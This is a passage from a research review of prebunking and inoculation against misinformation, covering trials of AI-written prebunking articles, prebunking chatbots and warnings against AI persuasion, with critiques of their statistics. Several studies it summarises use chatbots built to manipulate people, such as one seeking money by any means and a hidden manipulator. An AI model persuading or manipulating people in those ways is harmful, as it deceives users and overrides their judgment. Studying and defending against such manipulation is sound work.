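The smallest extension of protection is to new claims on the same subject. McGuire's refutations gave no protection against new objections when the attack followed immediately. But a meta-analysis of decades of experiments (Banas and Rains, 2010) found that inoculation worked equally well against objections it had covered and objections it had not. This may be because a warning prompts people to think of their own counterarguments, or because facts about a subject often answer more than one claim. For example, people who learn how officials check signatures on ballots can use that knowledge against several different rumours about fraud.

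The meta-analysis gives less support to McGuire's explanation of why this happens. Banas and Rains did not find that inoculations that produced more threat gave more resistance. They also did not find that resistance grows during the first days, as it should if people need time to gather arguments. Resistance was about the same immediately and after a moderate delay, and declined after about two weeks. Maertens and colleagues, whose text had its largest effect immediately, doubt that protection needs time to develop. But their petition argued against the same belief their message had defended, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether people get better at answering new objections over time.

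Some evidence suggests that protection lasts longer when the inoculation covers different arguments from the later attack. *The conundrum of the timing of counterarguing effects in resistance* (Pfau, Compton and colleagues, 2006), as summarised on a Dartmouth website, measured how many counterarguments people produced. Inoculations that refuted the same arguments as the later attack did best at first, but their effect deteriorated, and those that refuted different arguments were better at keeping people arguing back. Reminders sent 5 to 21 days after the inoculation sustained counterarguing for up to 44 days. However, people can produce counterarguments and still change their minds, and some of the counterarguments may have been weak.

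Protection that carries over to new subjects matters a great deal against chatbots, because they can make far more claims in one conversation than an inoculation could refute in advance.

### New subjects with the same technique

Technique-based inoculation is meant to carry over to new subjects, and several experiments suggest that it does, at least for a short time. Psychonomic Society's *An ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure* describes a demanding test by Lewandowsky and Yesilada. Their video used harmless examples to teach people to spot hasty generalisations, polarisation and appeals to emotion. In one example, a person notices that four British friends prefer Galaxy chocolate to Cadbury and concludes that everyone in the country does. Participants then watched an Islamophobic or a radical-Islamist video. A control group watched the same extremist material after a video about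 bitcoin and the origin of money. Maertens and colleagues count the experiment among the successful tests of video inoculation.

Their own video experiments are a cleaner test of recognition. Each participant saw ten news stories, each randomly shown in a manipulative or a neutral version written for the experiments. Knowing about the subject could not help anyone tell the versions apart, so the immediate gain of 0.30 SD must come from noticing how the posts were written.

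How much it helps to recognise a persuasion technique on a new subject depends on how well the technique separates true claims from false ones there. The evidence on climate change is not encouraging. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) used a classifier to look for persuasion techniques in 7,240 paragraphs of media coverage and chose seven that appeared in both mainstream and misinforming outlets. They added these techniques to true and false statements and showed them to 5,121 people in five European countries. On average, the techniques reduced agreement with the statements, mainly by reducing agreement with the true ones.

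Name-calling lowered agreement with both true and false statements, so people already seem to distrust those who use it, and a lesson about it may add little. Appeals to authority and the black-and-white fallacy helped false claims relative to true ones, so they are better candidates for a lesson. But a lesson against appeals to authority could easily backfire, because an honest article would also begin with "Experts in climate science confirm", and expert agreement is the best evidence most readers have.

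### New techniques

A lesson on emotional language might also help people notice a false dichotomy, if it makes them think harder about how a post is meant to influence them. Maertens and colleagues write that their video protected people against a wide range of techniques. But their main result is an average across all the manipulative posts, so it could reflect improvement on emotional posts alone.

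General suspicion can also be mistaken for carry-over. If a lesson on emotional language only makes people slightly more doubtful of every post, they will also be more doubtful of posts that use a false dichotomy. The wider the range of posts people reject after a narrow lesson, the more likely they are to have just become more suspicious.

A convincing test would need posts that use an untaught technique and equally obscure posts that use none. If protection carries over, the training should make people doubt the first kind more, but not the second kind. Until an experiment shows this clearly, a campaign should assume it has to teach each technique separately.

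### New media, including conversation

Some changes of medium seem to weaken protection only a little. In the video experiments, people watched a lesson and applied it to written posts. Banas also asked the researchers how their account would apply to attacks by film. Banas and Miller had used film attacks in a 2013 experiment on conspiracy theories, where inoculation with specific facts protected people better than inoculation about faulty logic.

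A live conversation is a bigger change, and none of these experiments included one. A person reading a post can stop and recall a lesson, but in a conversation they have to recall it while working out what to reply, and again after each long message from the chatbot.

People have to notice that a lesson applies, as well as remember it. Maertens and colleagues suggest that lessons on techniques may fade faster partly because people find it harder to recognise an attack, and so aren't reminded of the lesson. If that is right, a polite chatbot listing facts could persuade people who would still get full marks on a quiz about the lesson. Practising in conversation might solve this, because the practice would resemble the attack.

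### Narrow lessons, broad lessons and reminders

Maertens and colleagues suggest a trade-off. A lesson about one claim has little content, so people remember it longer and recognise the attack more easily. A lesson about techniques covers more but is harder to remember and apply. This is plausible and fits their finding that a text on climate change still had an effect after a month, while games and videos lost theirs within two weeks.

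But this compares experiments that differed in several ways at once. The text differed from the game and videos in format and subject as well as breadth, and people who read it only had to estimate a percentage. Maertens and colleagues also cite a study by Basol and colleagues in which technique-based texts faded faster than technique-based games, so format matters too. Pfau and colleagues' results point the other way, at least within a single subject. The trade-off is good enough to plan with, though nobody has measured how large it is.

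Protection from the text had fallen to about half of its initial strength by day 8. After a repeat that day, it was at 64% of its initial strength three weeks later. A health agency that wants to keep protection above half would therefore send the message, repeat it after a week and then send a reminder about once a month. For a technique-based video without practice questions, it should probably leave no more than two weeks between reminders.

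The number of reminders depends on how many lessons people need. Five rumours with a monthly reminder for each would take 60 messages per person per year. One technique with a reminder every two weeks would take 26, but three techniques, as in the European campaign, would take 78. A broad lesson therefore saves effort only if one or two techniques account for most of the misleading content that people meet. These numbers may be too high, because forgetting usually slows with each repetition, so reminders could become less frequent. Measuring how much less frequent would take an experiment with several boosters over many months.

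Reminders also have to reach the same people as the original lesson. If 12% of users watch the original advertisement and 12% watch the reminder, and watching one doesn't affect the chance of watching the other, 1.4% see both. The real figure would be higher, because someone who watched the first is more likely to watch the second, but it can't exceed 12%. The people left out would tend to be the least interested in the subject.

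When the date of an attack is predictable, giving the lessons shortly beforehand can replace some of the reminders. An election campaign could save its lessons for the last two weeks before the vote. People using AI to persuade voters have a similar reason to wait, since the effects of AI persuasion also fade. A subject like vaccines has no such date, because a parent might ask a chatbot about them at any time.

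## What trials of AI-written and AI-spoken prebunking found

In two trials with nearly 10,000 American voters, people who received an AI-written prebunking message believed false election rumours slightly less than people who did not, and some of the difference remained at least a week later. Neither trial included messages that people had written without AI, so we don't know whether an expert would have done better. We also have no good evidence yet that a chatbot protects people better than a page of text.

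### One prompt for five rumours

Linegar and colleagues ran the first trial in August 2024 and published it in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an inoculation article for each of five rumours, including one about impossibly old people on voter rolls and one about hacked election technology. They then randomly assigned one of the rumours to each of 4,293 registered voters. About half of the voters read the inoculation article on their rumour, and the rest read an AI-written article about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read an article promoting their rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart.

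On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 in the inoculated group. The effect was therefore about half a point, or 0.23 SD. (Linegar and colleagues describe the control group's rise as around 5 SD, but they seem to have divided by the standard error of the average, which is far smaller than the SD.)

Most of this effect came from preventing the Breitbart article from persuading people, which is the purpose of prebunking. Democrats show this most clearly because few of them believed the rumours to begin with. Their average belief rose from 2.60 to 3.30 without the inoculation and only from 2.67 to 2.82 with it.

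The effect depended heavily on how persuasive the attack was. The article about voter rolls raised belief by 1.01 points in the control group and by only 0.05 points in the inoculated group. Another rumour was that the "blue shift", in which Democrats gain ground as officials count more ballots after election night, is evidence of fraud. The Breitbart article about it did not raise belief on average, and the inoculation had no detectable effect. One prebunking trial may therefore find a larger effect than another just because it used a more persuasive attack.

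A week later, the inoculated group still believed the prebunked rumours less than the control group did, though the difference had shrunk. The inoculation had also initially raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.19 points, but that gain was no longer significant.

Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that purely AI-generated articles in this trial did no worse than those that also received human review, and Linegar makes the same claim in Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*. The evidence for this is thin because the researchers had refined the prompt on only one of the five rumours, about widespread voter fraud. Comparing "human-assisted" with "AI-only" articles therefore means comparing one rumour with four others, each of which had its own Breitbart article and only about 860 participants. The researchers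 also hadn't preregistered the comparison. It suggests that the prompt doesn't fail badly on new rumours, but it can't show that human review adds nothing.

### An article or a conversation

In the second trial, run between 24 October and 4 November, just before the 2024 presidential election, Linegar and colleagues surveyed 5,432 registered voters and randomly assigned each to read an article or chat with a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced both. The inoculation covered either voting by non-citizens or errors in voter rolls, such as dead people who are still registered. Control participants read or chatted about making a plan to vote and about laws that stop people with criminal convictions from voting. Everyone then read two short published articles promoting rumours on their assigned topic.

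GPT-4o wrote the inoculation articles using the prompt from the August trial. The chatbot drew on the same articles, along with facts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US government agency. It divided the work among three AI agents:

- One agent read each message from the user and worked out whether it was an answer, a follow-up question, a disagreement or something off-topic. It also looked for signs of frustration and for attempts to manipulate the chatbot.
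- Another kept track of the script and decided whether to ask a follow-up question, repeat the last question or move on.
- The third wrote the reply, based on the articles, the CISA facts and the conversation so far.

The chatbot followed a script. It first offered a refresher on claims of election fraud, then presented and discussed two articles in turn, and finally asked whether the user's thinking about the claims had changed. Users could raise their own points, but the chatbot always tried to return to the script. The script makes the chatbot safer than an open-ended one, but less able to follow up on what a particular user cares about.

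These are the effects for articles and chatbot together, in points on a scale from 0 to 10 (n.s. means not statistically significant):

| Group | Belief in covered rumours, straight away | Belief in covered rumours, after the election | Trust in national count, straight away | Trust in national count, after the election |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.08 (n.s.) |
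| Democrats | −0.29 | −0.07 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) |
| Independents | −0.30 | −0.35 | +0.14 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Republicans | −0.31 | −0.19 (n.s.) | +0.25 | +0.06 (n.s.) |

The effect on belief in the rumours was small, about 3 points on a 100-point scale, whereas a conversation with a persuasive chatbot typically moves political opinions by 9 or 10. The effect was almost the same in every party, even though Republicans' belief in the rumours averaged about 7 before the trial and Democrats' about 2.5. The message showed no sign of backfiring among people who already believed the rumours.

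About a third of randomised participants didn't finish the survey, with slightly more dropping out of the treatment group than the control group. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about the extra dropouts, the immediate effect on rumours would still have been 0.14 points.

Participants answered the same questions again between 11 and 15 November, without reading any new misinformation first. The remaining difference of 0.20 points shows that the October articles had left the inoculated group believing the rumours less. It doesn't show whether these people would have resisted new misinformation in November, which a campaign would want to know. The August trial has the same limitation.

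It is also unclear whether the gain in trust faded. After Donald Trump won, Republicans' trust in the national count rose by about a point relative to Democrats', several times the effect of the prebunking. The November estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.21, so the original gain of 0.16 could have persisted without being detected.

### The article did at least as well

Linegar and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article. Against the rumours, it seems to have worked worse. These are the immediate effects by format, with 95% confidence intervals:

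| Outcome | Article (624 people) | Chatbot (4,808 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in covered rumours | −0.61 (−0.92 to −0.30) | −0.27 (−0.38 to −0.16) |
| Trust in national count | 0.00 (−0.20 to 0.20) | +0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) |

The researchers put about 90% of participants in the chatbot group because they mainly wanted a precise estimate for the chatbot. That left only 624 for the article, roughly half of whom were controls. The gap on rumours is of borderline statistical significance, with a p-value of about 0.05 in a simple model and 0.08 in one that adjusts for people's earlier beliefs. Linegar and colleagues sensibly conclude only that the two formats performed comparably.

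The August trial gives some reason to think the article's large effect wasn't a fluke, since its articles reduced belief by about 0.5 points. But those articles came from a different model and were tested against different attacks.

Many people assigned to the chatbot barely used it. The survey sent them to a separate website, and 31% sent fewer than three messages. If the chatbot had no effect on these people, its effect on the others was about 0.4 points (0.27 divided by the 67% of the treatment group who sent at least three). Low use would then explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

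Linegar and colleagues also report that the pooled effect rises from 0.32 to 0.46 points when they leave out people who hardly engaged with the article or chatbot. This figure is less trustworthy than the main one because the subject of the conversation affected who stayed, and the people who left may well have been the hardest to convince. Among Republicans, 71% of the control group sent at least three messages, compared with 64% of those whose chatbot was meant to discuss election fraud.

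The difference between formats wasn't significant for trust in the election either. The chatbot may still have increased trust more, perhaps because people could ask their own questions about vote counting.

An election office choosing between the article and the chatbot today should start with the article. It is easier to check, costs almost nothing per additional reader and appears to protect against rumours at least as well. The chatbot would be worth the extra cost only if it had some other benefit.

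### Rumours that the message did not cover

In the October trial, prebunking surprisingly seemed to work better on the topic it left out. People inoculated against rumours about voter rolls also rated rumours about non-citizen voting, and vice versa. Belief in rumours on the topic left out fell by 0.48 points, compared with 0.32 for the covered ones. In November, the reductions were 0.44 and 0.20 points respectively. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broad resistance to election misinformation.

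The scores for the covered rumours and the other rumours are probably not on the same scale. In the simplest model, the control group's later score on the other rumours is 1.13 plus 0.89 times the earlier score. Average scores hardly changed, so the average must be around 10, because 1.13 + 0.89 × 10 is about 10. On a scale from 0 to 10, that would mean nearly everyone was certain the other rumours were true, when average belief in the covered rumours was only 4.7. The researchers probably added up the ratings of two rumours, giving a scale from 0 to 20. The effect per rumour would then be 0.24 points straight away and 0.22 in November.

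That is still three-quarters of the immediate effect on the covered rumours, but it doesn't establish cross-protection. Everyone had just read two articles promoting the covered rumours and none promoting the others. Only the effect on the covered rumours therefore shows how well people resisted misleading articles, because the other effect shows just that the message changed their minds about a related claim. To test cross-protection properly, the researchers would have needed to show some people misleading articles on the topic that their inoculation had left out.

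The topics were also closely related. Both concern people who are on the voter rolls and shouldn't be, so an explanation of how officials check registrations answers both. The result provides little evidence on whether the same message would help with a rumour about tampered voting machines, and none on vaccines.

A more worrying explanation, that people had just become readier to reject any claim about elections, seems unlikely to be the main one. The main outcomes didn't include true statements that would reveal such general suspicion, but the inoculated group came to trust the national count more, which people suspicious of everything presumably would not have done. In the August trial, inoculation also increased confidence in true facts about elections. However, some participants may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted.

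### Arguing with a chatbot

The Caltech chatbot did most of the refuting itself, which may be why it had no advantage over an article. Forty, the chatbot built by Szabó and colleagues, leaves the refuting to the user. It presents a misconception as true, asks the user to disprove it, and pushes for evidence when the user merely disagrees.

The researchers analysed results from 61 people, after excluding four who failed an attention check. Every participant took four lessons, one each on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene, and protecting nature. They talked to Forty in one lesson, read an essay supporting the true belief in another, wrote refutations of four misconceptions in another, and got no preparation in the remaining one. The researchers varied which method went with which topic. Each lesson ended with a persuasive text attacking the true belief.

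Comparing people with themselves is an efficient design for a small study, because some people are much easier to persuade than others. Here, though, the results depend on which analysis one reads. These are the average falls in certainty on McGuire's 15-point scale, and the protection that each method gave according to a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and topics:

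| Preparation | Fall during the attack | Fall from start to finish | Protection in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.18 | 2.23 | not applicable |
| Reading | 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.45 (n.s.) |
| Writing | 1.62 | 1.64 | 0.04 (n.s.) |
| Chatbot | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.32 (n.s.) |

The chatbot did far better than anything else in the first column, but reading did best in the other two. The chatbot's first-column advantage was significant over no preparation (p = 0.001) and just short of significance over reading and writing (p = 0.07 and 0.08). In the model, no method had a significant benefit.

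Szabó and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did beat reading and writing once they controlled for how easily each person was persuaded. They did this by subtracting each person's change in certainty in a lesson from the same person's change in the lesson without preparation. Something other than this adjustment must have lowered the p-values to 0.004 and 0.033, because a paired comparison should give the same answer with or without it. Suppose that a person's certainty changes by *n* points with no preparation, *r* after reading and *k* after the chatbot. The adjusted scores for reading and the chatbot are *n* − *r* and *n* − *k*. The *n* cancels out when they are compared, so the gap between them is *r* − *k*, exactly as it was before the adjustment.

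The treatment of outliers is a plausible explanation for the discrepancy. Before the analysis, the researchers removed values far outside the range of the middle half of participants. If most people barely changed their minds after talking to Forty, this rule would remove the few whose certainty fell sharply and make the chatbot look more effective than it was. The averages suggest that something like this happened. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot lesson and ended 1.35 points below where it started, which implies a fall of about 1.6 points during the attack, rather than 0.50.

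The study therefore shows that people can practise refuting misinformation with a chatbot, but not whether this protects them better than reading an essay. It also doesn't show how long any protection lasts, because the attack came immediately afterwards.

In the conversations, Forty adapted well to different people. It gave a beginner search terms and a scientific database to try, and it let someone who reasoned well do without sources. But it struggled with people who replied only "ok", because it had nothing to build on. One user complained that it seemed to change its position, and another said they had lost a little confidence in their own belief. Szabó and colleagues attribute part of the problem to Forty's conflicting roles of attacking the user's belief and helping the user defend it, since an obviously helpful chatbot isn't much of a threat. They suggest using a separate chatbot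 for each role.

### AI presenters

The evidence on AI presenters comes from PERIL's *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, a summary of two randomised trials from 2026. PERIL is a research lab at American University that studies extremism. Each of its short videos uses an antisemitic narrative to explain a manipulation technique. A video on Holocaust distortion, for example, shows how people create doubt by asking misleading questions about settled facts.

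The first trial followed 2,394 American adults for about a month. Some watched a human presenter and others an AI avatar labelled "AI Generated", while a control group watched nothing. PERIL then tested whether people could recognise the technique in a new post that had nothing to do with antisemitism:

| Time of test | Correct without a video | Correct with a video | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
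| Straight away | 43% | 72% | 29 points |
| About two weeks later | 58% | 72% | 14 points |
| About four and a half weeks later | 63% | 75% | 12 points |

The gap narrowed because the control group improved by 20 points without a lesson. The people who had watched a video didn't get worse, although PERIL describes the effect as fading and then levelling off. Participants may have learned what to look for by taking the tests, or the less attentive ones may have dropped out. The later posts may also have been easier, in which case the video group's steady scores could hide some forgetting. Without knowing which of these happened, we can't tell how long the lesson lasted.

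After four and a half weeks, 57% of viewers no longer remembered the video, but even they did better than the control group. This is compatible with Maertens and colleagues' finding that protection depends on memory, because people can forget where they learned something and still know it.

According to PERIL, the AI presenter taught people to recognise manipulation as well as the human did, although viewers liked and trusted it noticeably less. PERIL concludes that the benefit comes from the content rather than the presenter. This is plausible, but the summary omits both presenters' scores and the margins of error, so we can't tell how large a difference the trial could have missed. The benefit of the 20-second AI video faded more over time than that of the 45-second ones.

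The lack of trust may matter more outside the trial, for example on Instagram, where people can scroll past a presenter they don't like. PERIL recruited its participants through Prolific, a website where people do studies for money, so they had a reason to keep watching.

The second trial, with 3,698 adults, tested videos on three more techniques. Correct answers rose from 43% to 73% for scapegoating, from 23% to 58% for false causation (blaming broad social trends on one group) and from 66% to 87% for collective blame. PERIL says a stricter check showed that viewers weren't simply calling everything manipulative, but doesn't give the figures.

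However, the video on collective blame also made the antisemitic claim it discussed seem slightly more credible to viewers. The same thing happened when PERIL tested the video again and when it tested a version with a slightly different script. Viewers got 21 points better at naming the trick, so PERIL would have counted the video as a success if it had measured only recognition. The result is the clearest example so far of the objection by Fransen and colleagues that recognising manipulation is different from resisting it.

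### Why conversation suits debunking better

Conversation has worked much better for debunking than for prebunking. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which became known as DebunkBot, then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

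Later experiments support the result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) ran similar conversations with 955 people and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. Telling them this made no significant difference, which fits PERIL's view that content matters more than the messenger. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, the conversations also reduced belief among people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory.

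By comparison, the Caltech trial reduced average belief in the covered rumours by about 7%, from a starting point of 4.7. The comparison is rough because DebunkBot talked only to believers, whose belief had more room to decrease, while the Caltech participants read misinformation after their conversation and their chatbot had less to work with.

A person who already believes something can tell a chatbot why. If someone thinks that explosives brought down the Twin Towers because burning jet fuel can't melt steel, the chatbot can explain that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. A general article about the attacks might mostly address arguments that this person never found convincing.

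In prebunking, the person usually has no such reasons yet, so the chatbot, like the author of an article, has to guess which misleading argument they will meet and which part of it will appeal to them. For example, one participant talking with Forty wrote only "i think it is very important to protect nature", which gave the chatbot nothing to correct, so it asked them to find evidence. This may be good practice, but the chatbot would have set almost anyone the same exercise.

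A chatbot can still adjust to how much people know, what language they speak and what they ask. Using personal details to guess what might persuade them seems less promising. Those details are a poor guide to people's reasons, and such tailoring added little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

If this explanation is right, chatbots should do relatively better among people who already believe a rumour, because the conversation then amounts to debunking. The Caltech trial included many such people, particularly Republicans, but its article group was too small to test this well. A trial that split participants evenly between the two formats, and first asked believers for their reasons, could settle the question fairly cheaply.

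### What AI has added so far

The clearest gain is speed. Once the prompt is written, an official who spots a new rumour needs only an example of it and some reliable facts to get a draft. The Caltech team has released a public demonstration tool that does this. Linegar told Caltech that developing the prompt took skilled work, because the model had to describe each false claim clearly without repeating it word for word or making it persuasive.

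Even with AI, somebody still has to notice the rumour and establish the facts. In the August trial, the facts came from a CISA web page that is no longer online, so anyone repeating the trial today would have to use an archived copy or find another source. A model without such a source would have to rely on what it learned in training, which is risky for a very recent rumour.

PERIL's video on collective blame shows why prebunking videos need testing, but an AI system could produce a hundred of them in the time it takes to test one. Organisations could reduce the amount of testing by thoroughly testing a template and then checking a sample of the videos made from it, but they would need to measure both whether people believe the false claim and whether they still believe true ones.

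AI should also make it cheaper to reach people who speak other languages or don't read much, but this is still mostly untested. The Caltech trials used only English text, and Linegar and colleagues call for tests in other languages and in audio and video. Rani and colleagues made their Hindi video for such an audience, but it debunked misinformation rather than prebunking it. A translated prebunking message would also need local facts, since an explanation of how Arizona checks its voter rolls is no use in Brazil.

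Dialogue is the most distinctive thing AI offers, but it has the weakest evidence as a form of prebunking. It may be more useful for answering practical questions. Linegar and colleagues are working with state officials on chatbots that explain each state's election laws and procedures. A voter could ask one what happens to a postal ballot that arrives late and get the right answer before hearing a false one elsewhere, without signing up for a lesson on misinformation.

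## Whether prebunking holds against an AI persuader

Nobody seems to have given people a full inoculation and then had them argue with a persuasive chatbot. Inoculation trials nearly always test people against a fixed headline, post or article. The closest evidence comes from short warnings about AI. Chatbots were roughly a quarter to a half less persuasive when people read these warnings just before a political conversation. But such warnings also make people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs when the chatbot is right, and they have done little or nothing to protect people against AI-written articles and biased writing tools.

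### What a chatbot can get around

An inoculation contains a warning, a weakened example and a refutation. An adaptive persuader is a bigger problem for some of these parts than for others.

An AI persuader can easily sidestep the refutation. Suppose someone has learned that officials check the signatures on postal ballots, and tells this to a chatbot that is arguing that postal voting is full of fraud. The chatbot can concede the point and move on to out-of-date voter rolls, then to a real case of a forged ballot. It has so many claims available that it will probably reach one the inoculation did not cover, and the person will then have to find an answer alone.

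Lessons on manipulation techniques have a different weakness, since a chatbot that lists true but one-sided facts may use none of the techniques they teach.

The warning should hold up best, because a chatbot's attempt to change your mind is a reason to be careful whichever argument it uses. This fits persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist more once they recognise that someone intends to persuade them. However, recognising the intent isn't enough to identify which claims are wrong.

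### A warning just before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of this kind in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political question before and after at least three exchanges with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle.

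Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced. The text added that the models can serve purposes other than giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. The last point describes what a fact-listing chatbot does. The text included no weakened example or refutation, so it was a forewarning with a short explanation rather than an inoculation.

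In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some of them also read which side the chatbot would take. These are the reductions in how far opinions moved, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Warning | Model | Reduction (points) | 95% confidence interval |
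| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| General | Grok 4.5 | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| General, plus the chatbot's side | Grok 4.5 | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Naming the side the chatbot would argue added almost nothing, perhaps because the chatbot's first message made it obvious, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. If there is little benefit, a school or platform could use one general text without knowing what a given chatbot will argue.

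Orchinik and Rand's headline result is that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The average reduction in points was proportionally smaller. Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.42 points in the chatbot's direction. Warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 2.06 points, which is about a quarter of 8.42, not 48.1%.

The two results differ because of how the researchers combined the data. For the percentage, they calculated a separate reduction for each of 32 comparisons, 30 of which came from the second experiment and had only about 27 people per group. When such a small control group happens to move a lot, the warning's percentage reduction looks both larger and more precise, so that comparison gets more weight, which may have inflated the 48%. But a quarter may be too low, because people with strong opinions tend to give slightly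 milder answers when asked a second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, and a warning can't prevent that part of the 8.42 points. A reduction of between a quarter and a half is a fair summary.

If that reduction applied to the British experiments, where chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points, the effect would be about 5 to 7 points. The warning is well worth the few seconds it takes to read, but people who read it are still quite persuadable.

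The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI (trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the protection is specific to persuasion. But someone can trust AI in general and still resist every chatbot that argues with them, including an honest one. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings make people more discerning or just more sceptical. They also call for research on factual beliefs, since most of their political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides.

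The timing was also ideal for the warning, because people read it immediately before the conversation and answered the final questions immediately after. There was no later test, so it is unknown whether the warning would still help days later. Some people may also have reported less change because the warning made being persuaded seem foolish. The first experiment asked participants which of two housing organisations should get a $100 donation, a choice with consequences, but the main analysis averaged it with four survey questions.

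### When the chatbot is right

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison) shows how a warning can affect persuasion when the chatbot is correcting a mistake. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 had three rounds of conversation to change their minds, with instructions not to deceive them or make up evidence.

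Before the conversation, one group read that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts, without being told in which direction. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The heavier version of this warning also gave details about OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. A control group read nothing.

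In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.93 points with the lighter partisan warning and 0.86 with the heavier one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Among people who had firmly held the belief, 34.4% of the control group gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those given the heavier warning. Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the notice about bias in no particular direction.

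DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare the transcripts in pairs to see how people resisted. People who had read the heavier warning wrote more and argued back more, but were not clearly more dismissive. Inoculation is meant to encourage this kind of active resistance, but here people used it to defend a mistake. The heavier warning also slightly reduced their general trust in chatbots (by 0.10 SD) and made them less willing to have a conversation like this again.

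The result doesn't prove that Orchinik and Rand's warning would have the same drawback, since theirs did not mention parties. But neither warning gave people a way to tell good arguments from bad ones, so there is little reason to expect theirs to block only the bad ones.

### Learning how a model is trained

A longer lesson might do better. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers, and choose the reply that a reward system prefers, as in the main stages of training a chatbot. The game also includes examples of manipulation, and players write persuasive messages about losing weight.

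The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means, for no specific cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while promoting some hotels as "Featured". The money was imaginary, but the researchers asked people to treat it as real.

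Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, which is a smaller reduction when measured in people. In the control group, 32.4% of people paid the chatbot that had no cause, and the same reduction in odds would bring that down to about 22%, or about a third fewer people. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 66% lower odds (p = 0.045).

The success rate fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, but they see some signs of discernment. Players rated the hotel assistant as more truthful than the control group did. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more than the control group to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). These averages are weak evidence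 because they leave out everyone who refused, and probably only about a dozen people in the control group paid the chatbot with no cause.

It is also unclear whether the game helped by improving players' understanding of AI. Players reported knowing more about AI afterwards, but people who reported knowing more were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so lower trust doesn't explain the difference either. The game may simply have worked as a long forewarning, because players had just seen several examples of AI manipulating people. Fan and colleagues did no follow-up test, which might have helped to show whether players had learned something lasting or were only temporarily more alert.

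General resistance to persuasion does no harm when a chatbot demands money for nothing, but it can do harm when the persuader is a charity or a chatbot correcting a false belief. To measure protection properly, researchers need to test people with both honest and dishonest chatbots, just as they use both true and false headlines to measure discernment. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison in a trial with 120 people. It found that live warnings from a second AI cut a hidden manipulator's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, but an honest assistant's by only 8.6 percentage points.

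### Discrediting AI before people read an article

Warning people has had weaker results against articles. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written most of it, and the byline named either ChatGPT or an invented person. The article was about as influential with either byline.

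Some people first read a passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and make things up. Spearing and colleagues call this a source-focused inoculation, although it didn't present a weakened version of the article's argument or refute it. In the first experiment, the passage reduced trust in AI-generated information, but people relied on the article's claims about as much as before. The short warning ChatGPT used at the time, that it can make mistakes, had no detectable effect on trust or reliance.

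For the second experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT add invented experts and statistics to the article. They also expanded the passage, adding that AI can fabricate evidence and that people with a hidden agenda can use it to mislead others. Some participants read a 77-word debunking after the article, either alone or in addition to the passage. The reported test statistics imply that each approach removed roughly this much of the article's influence:

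| Measure | Influence removed | Significant reduction? |
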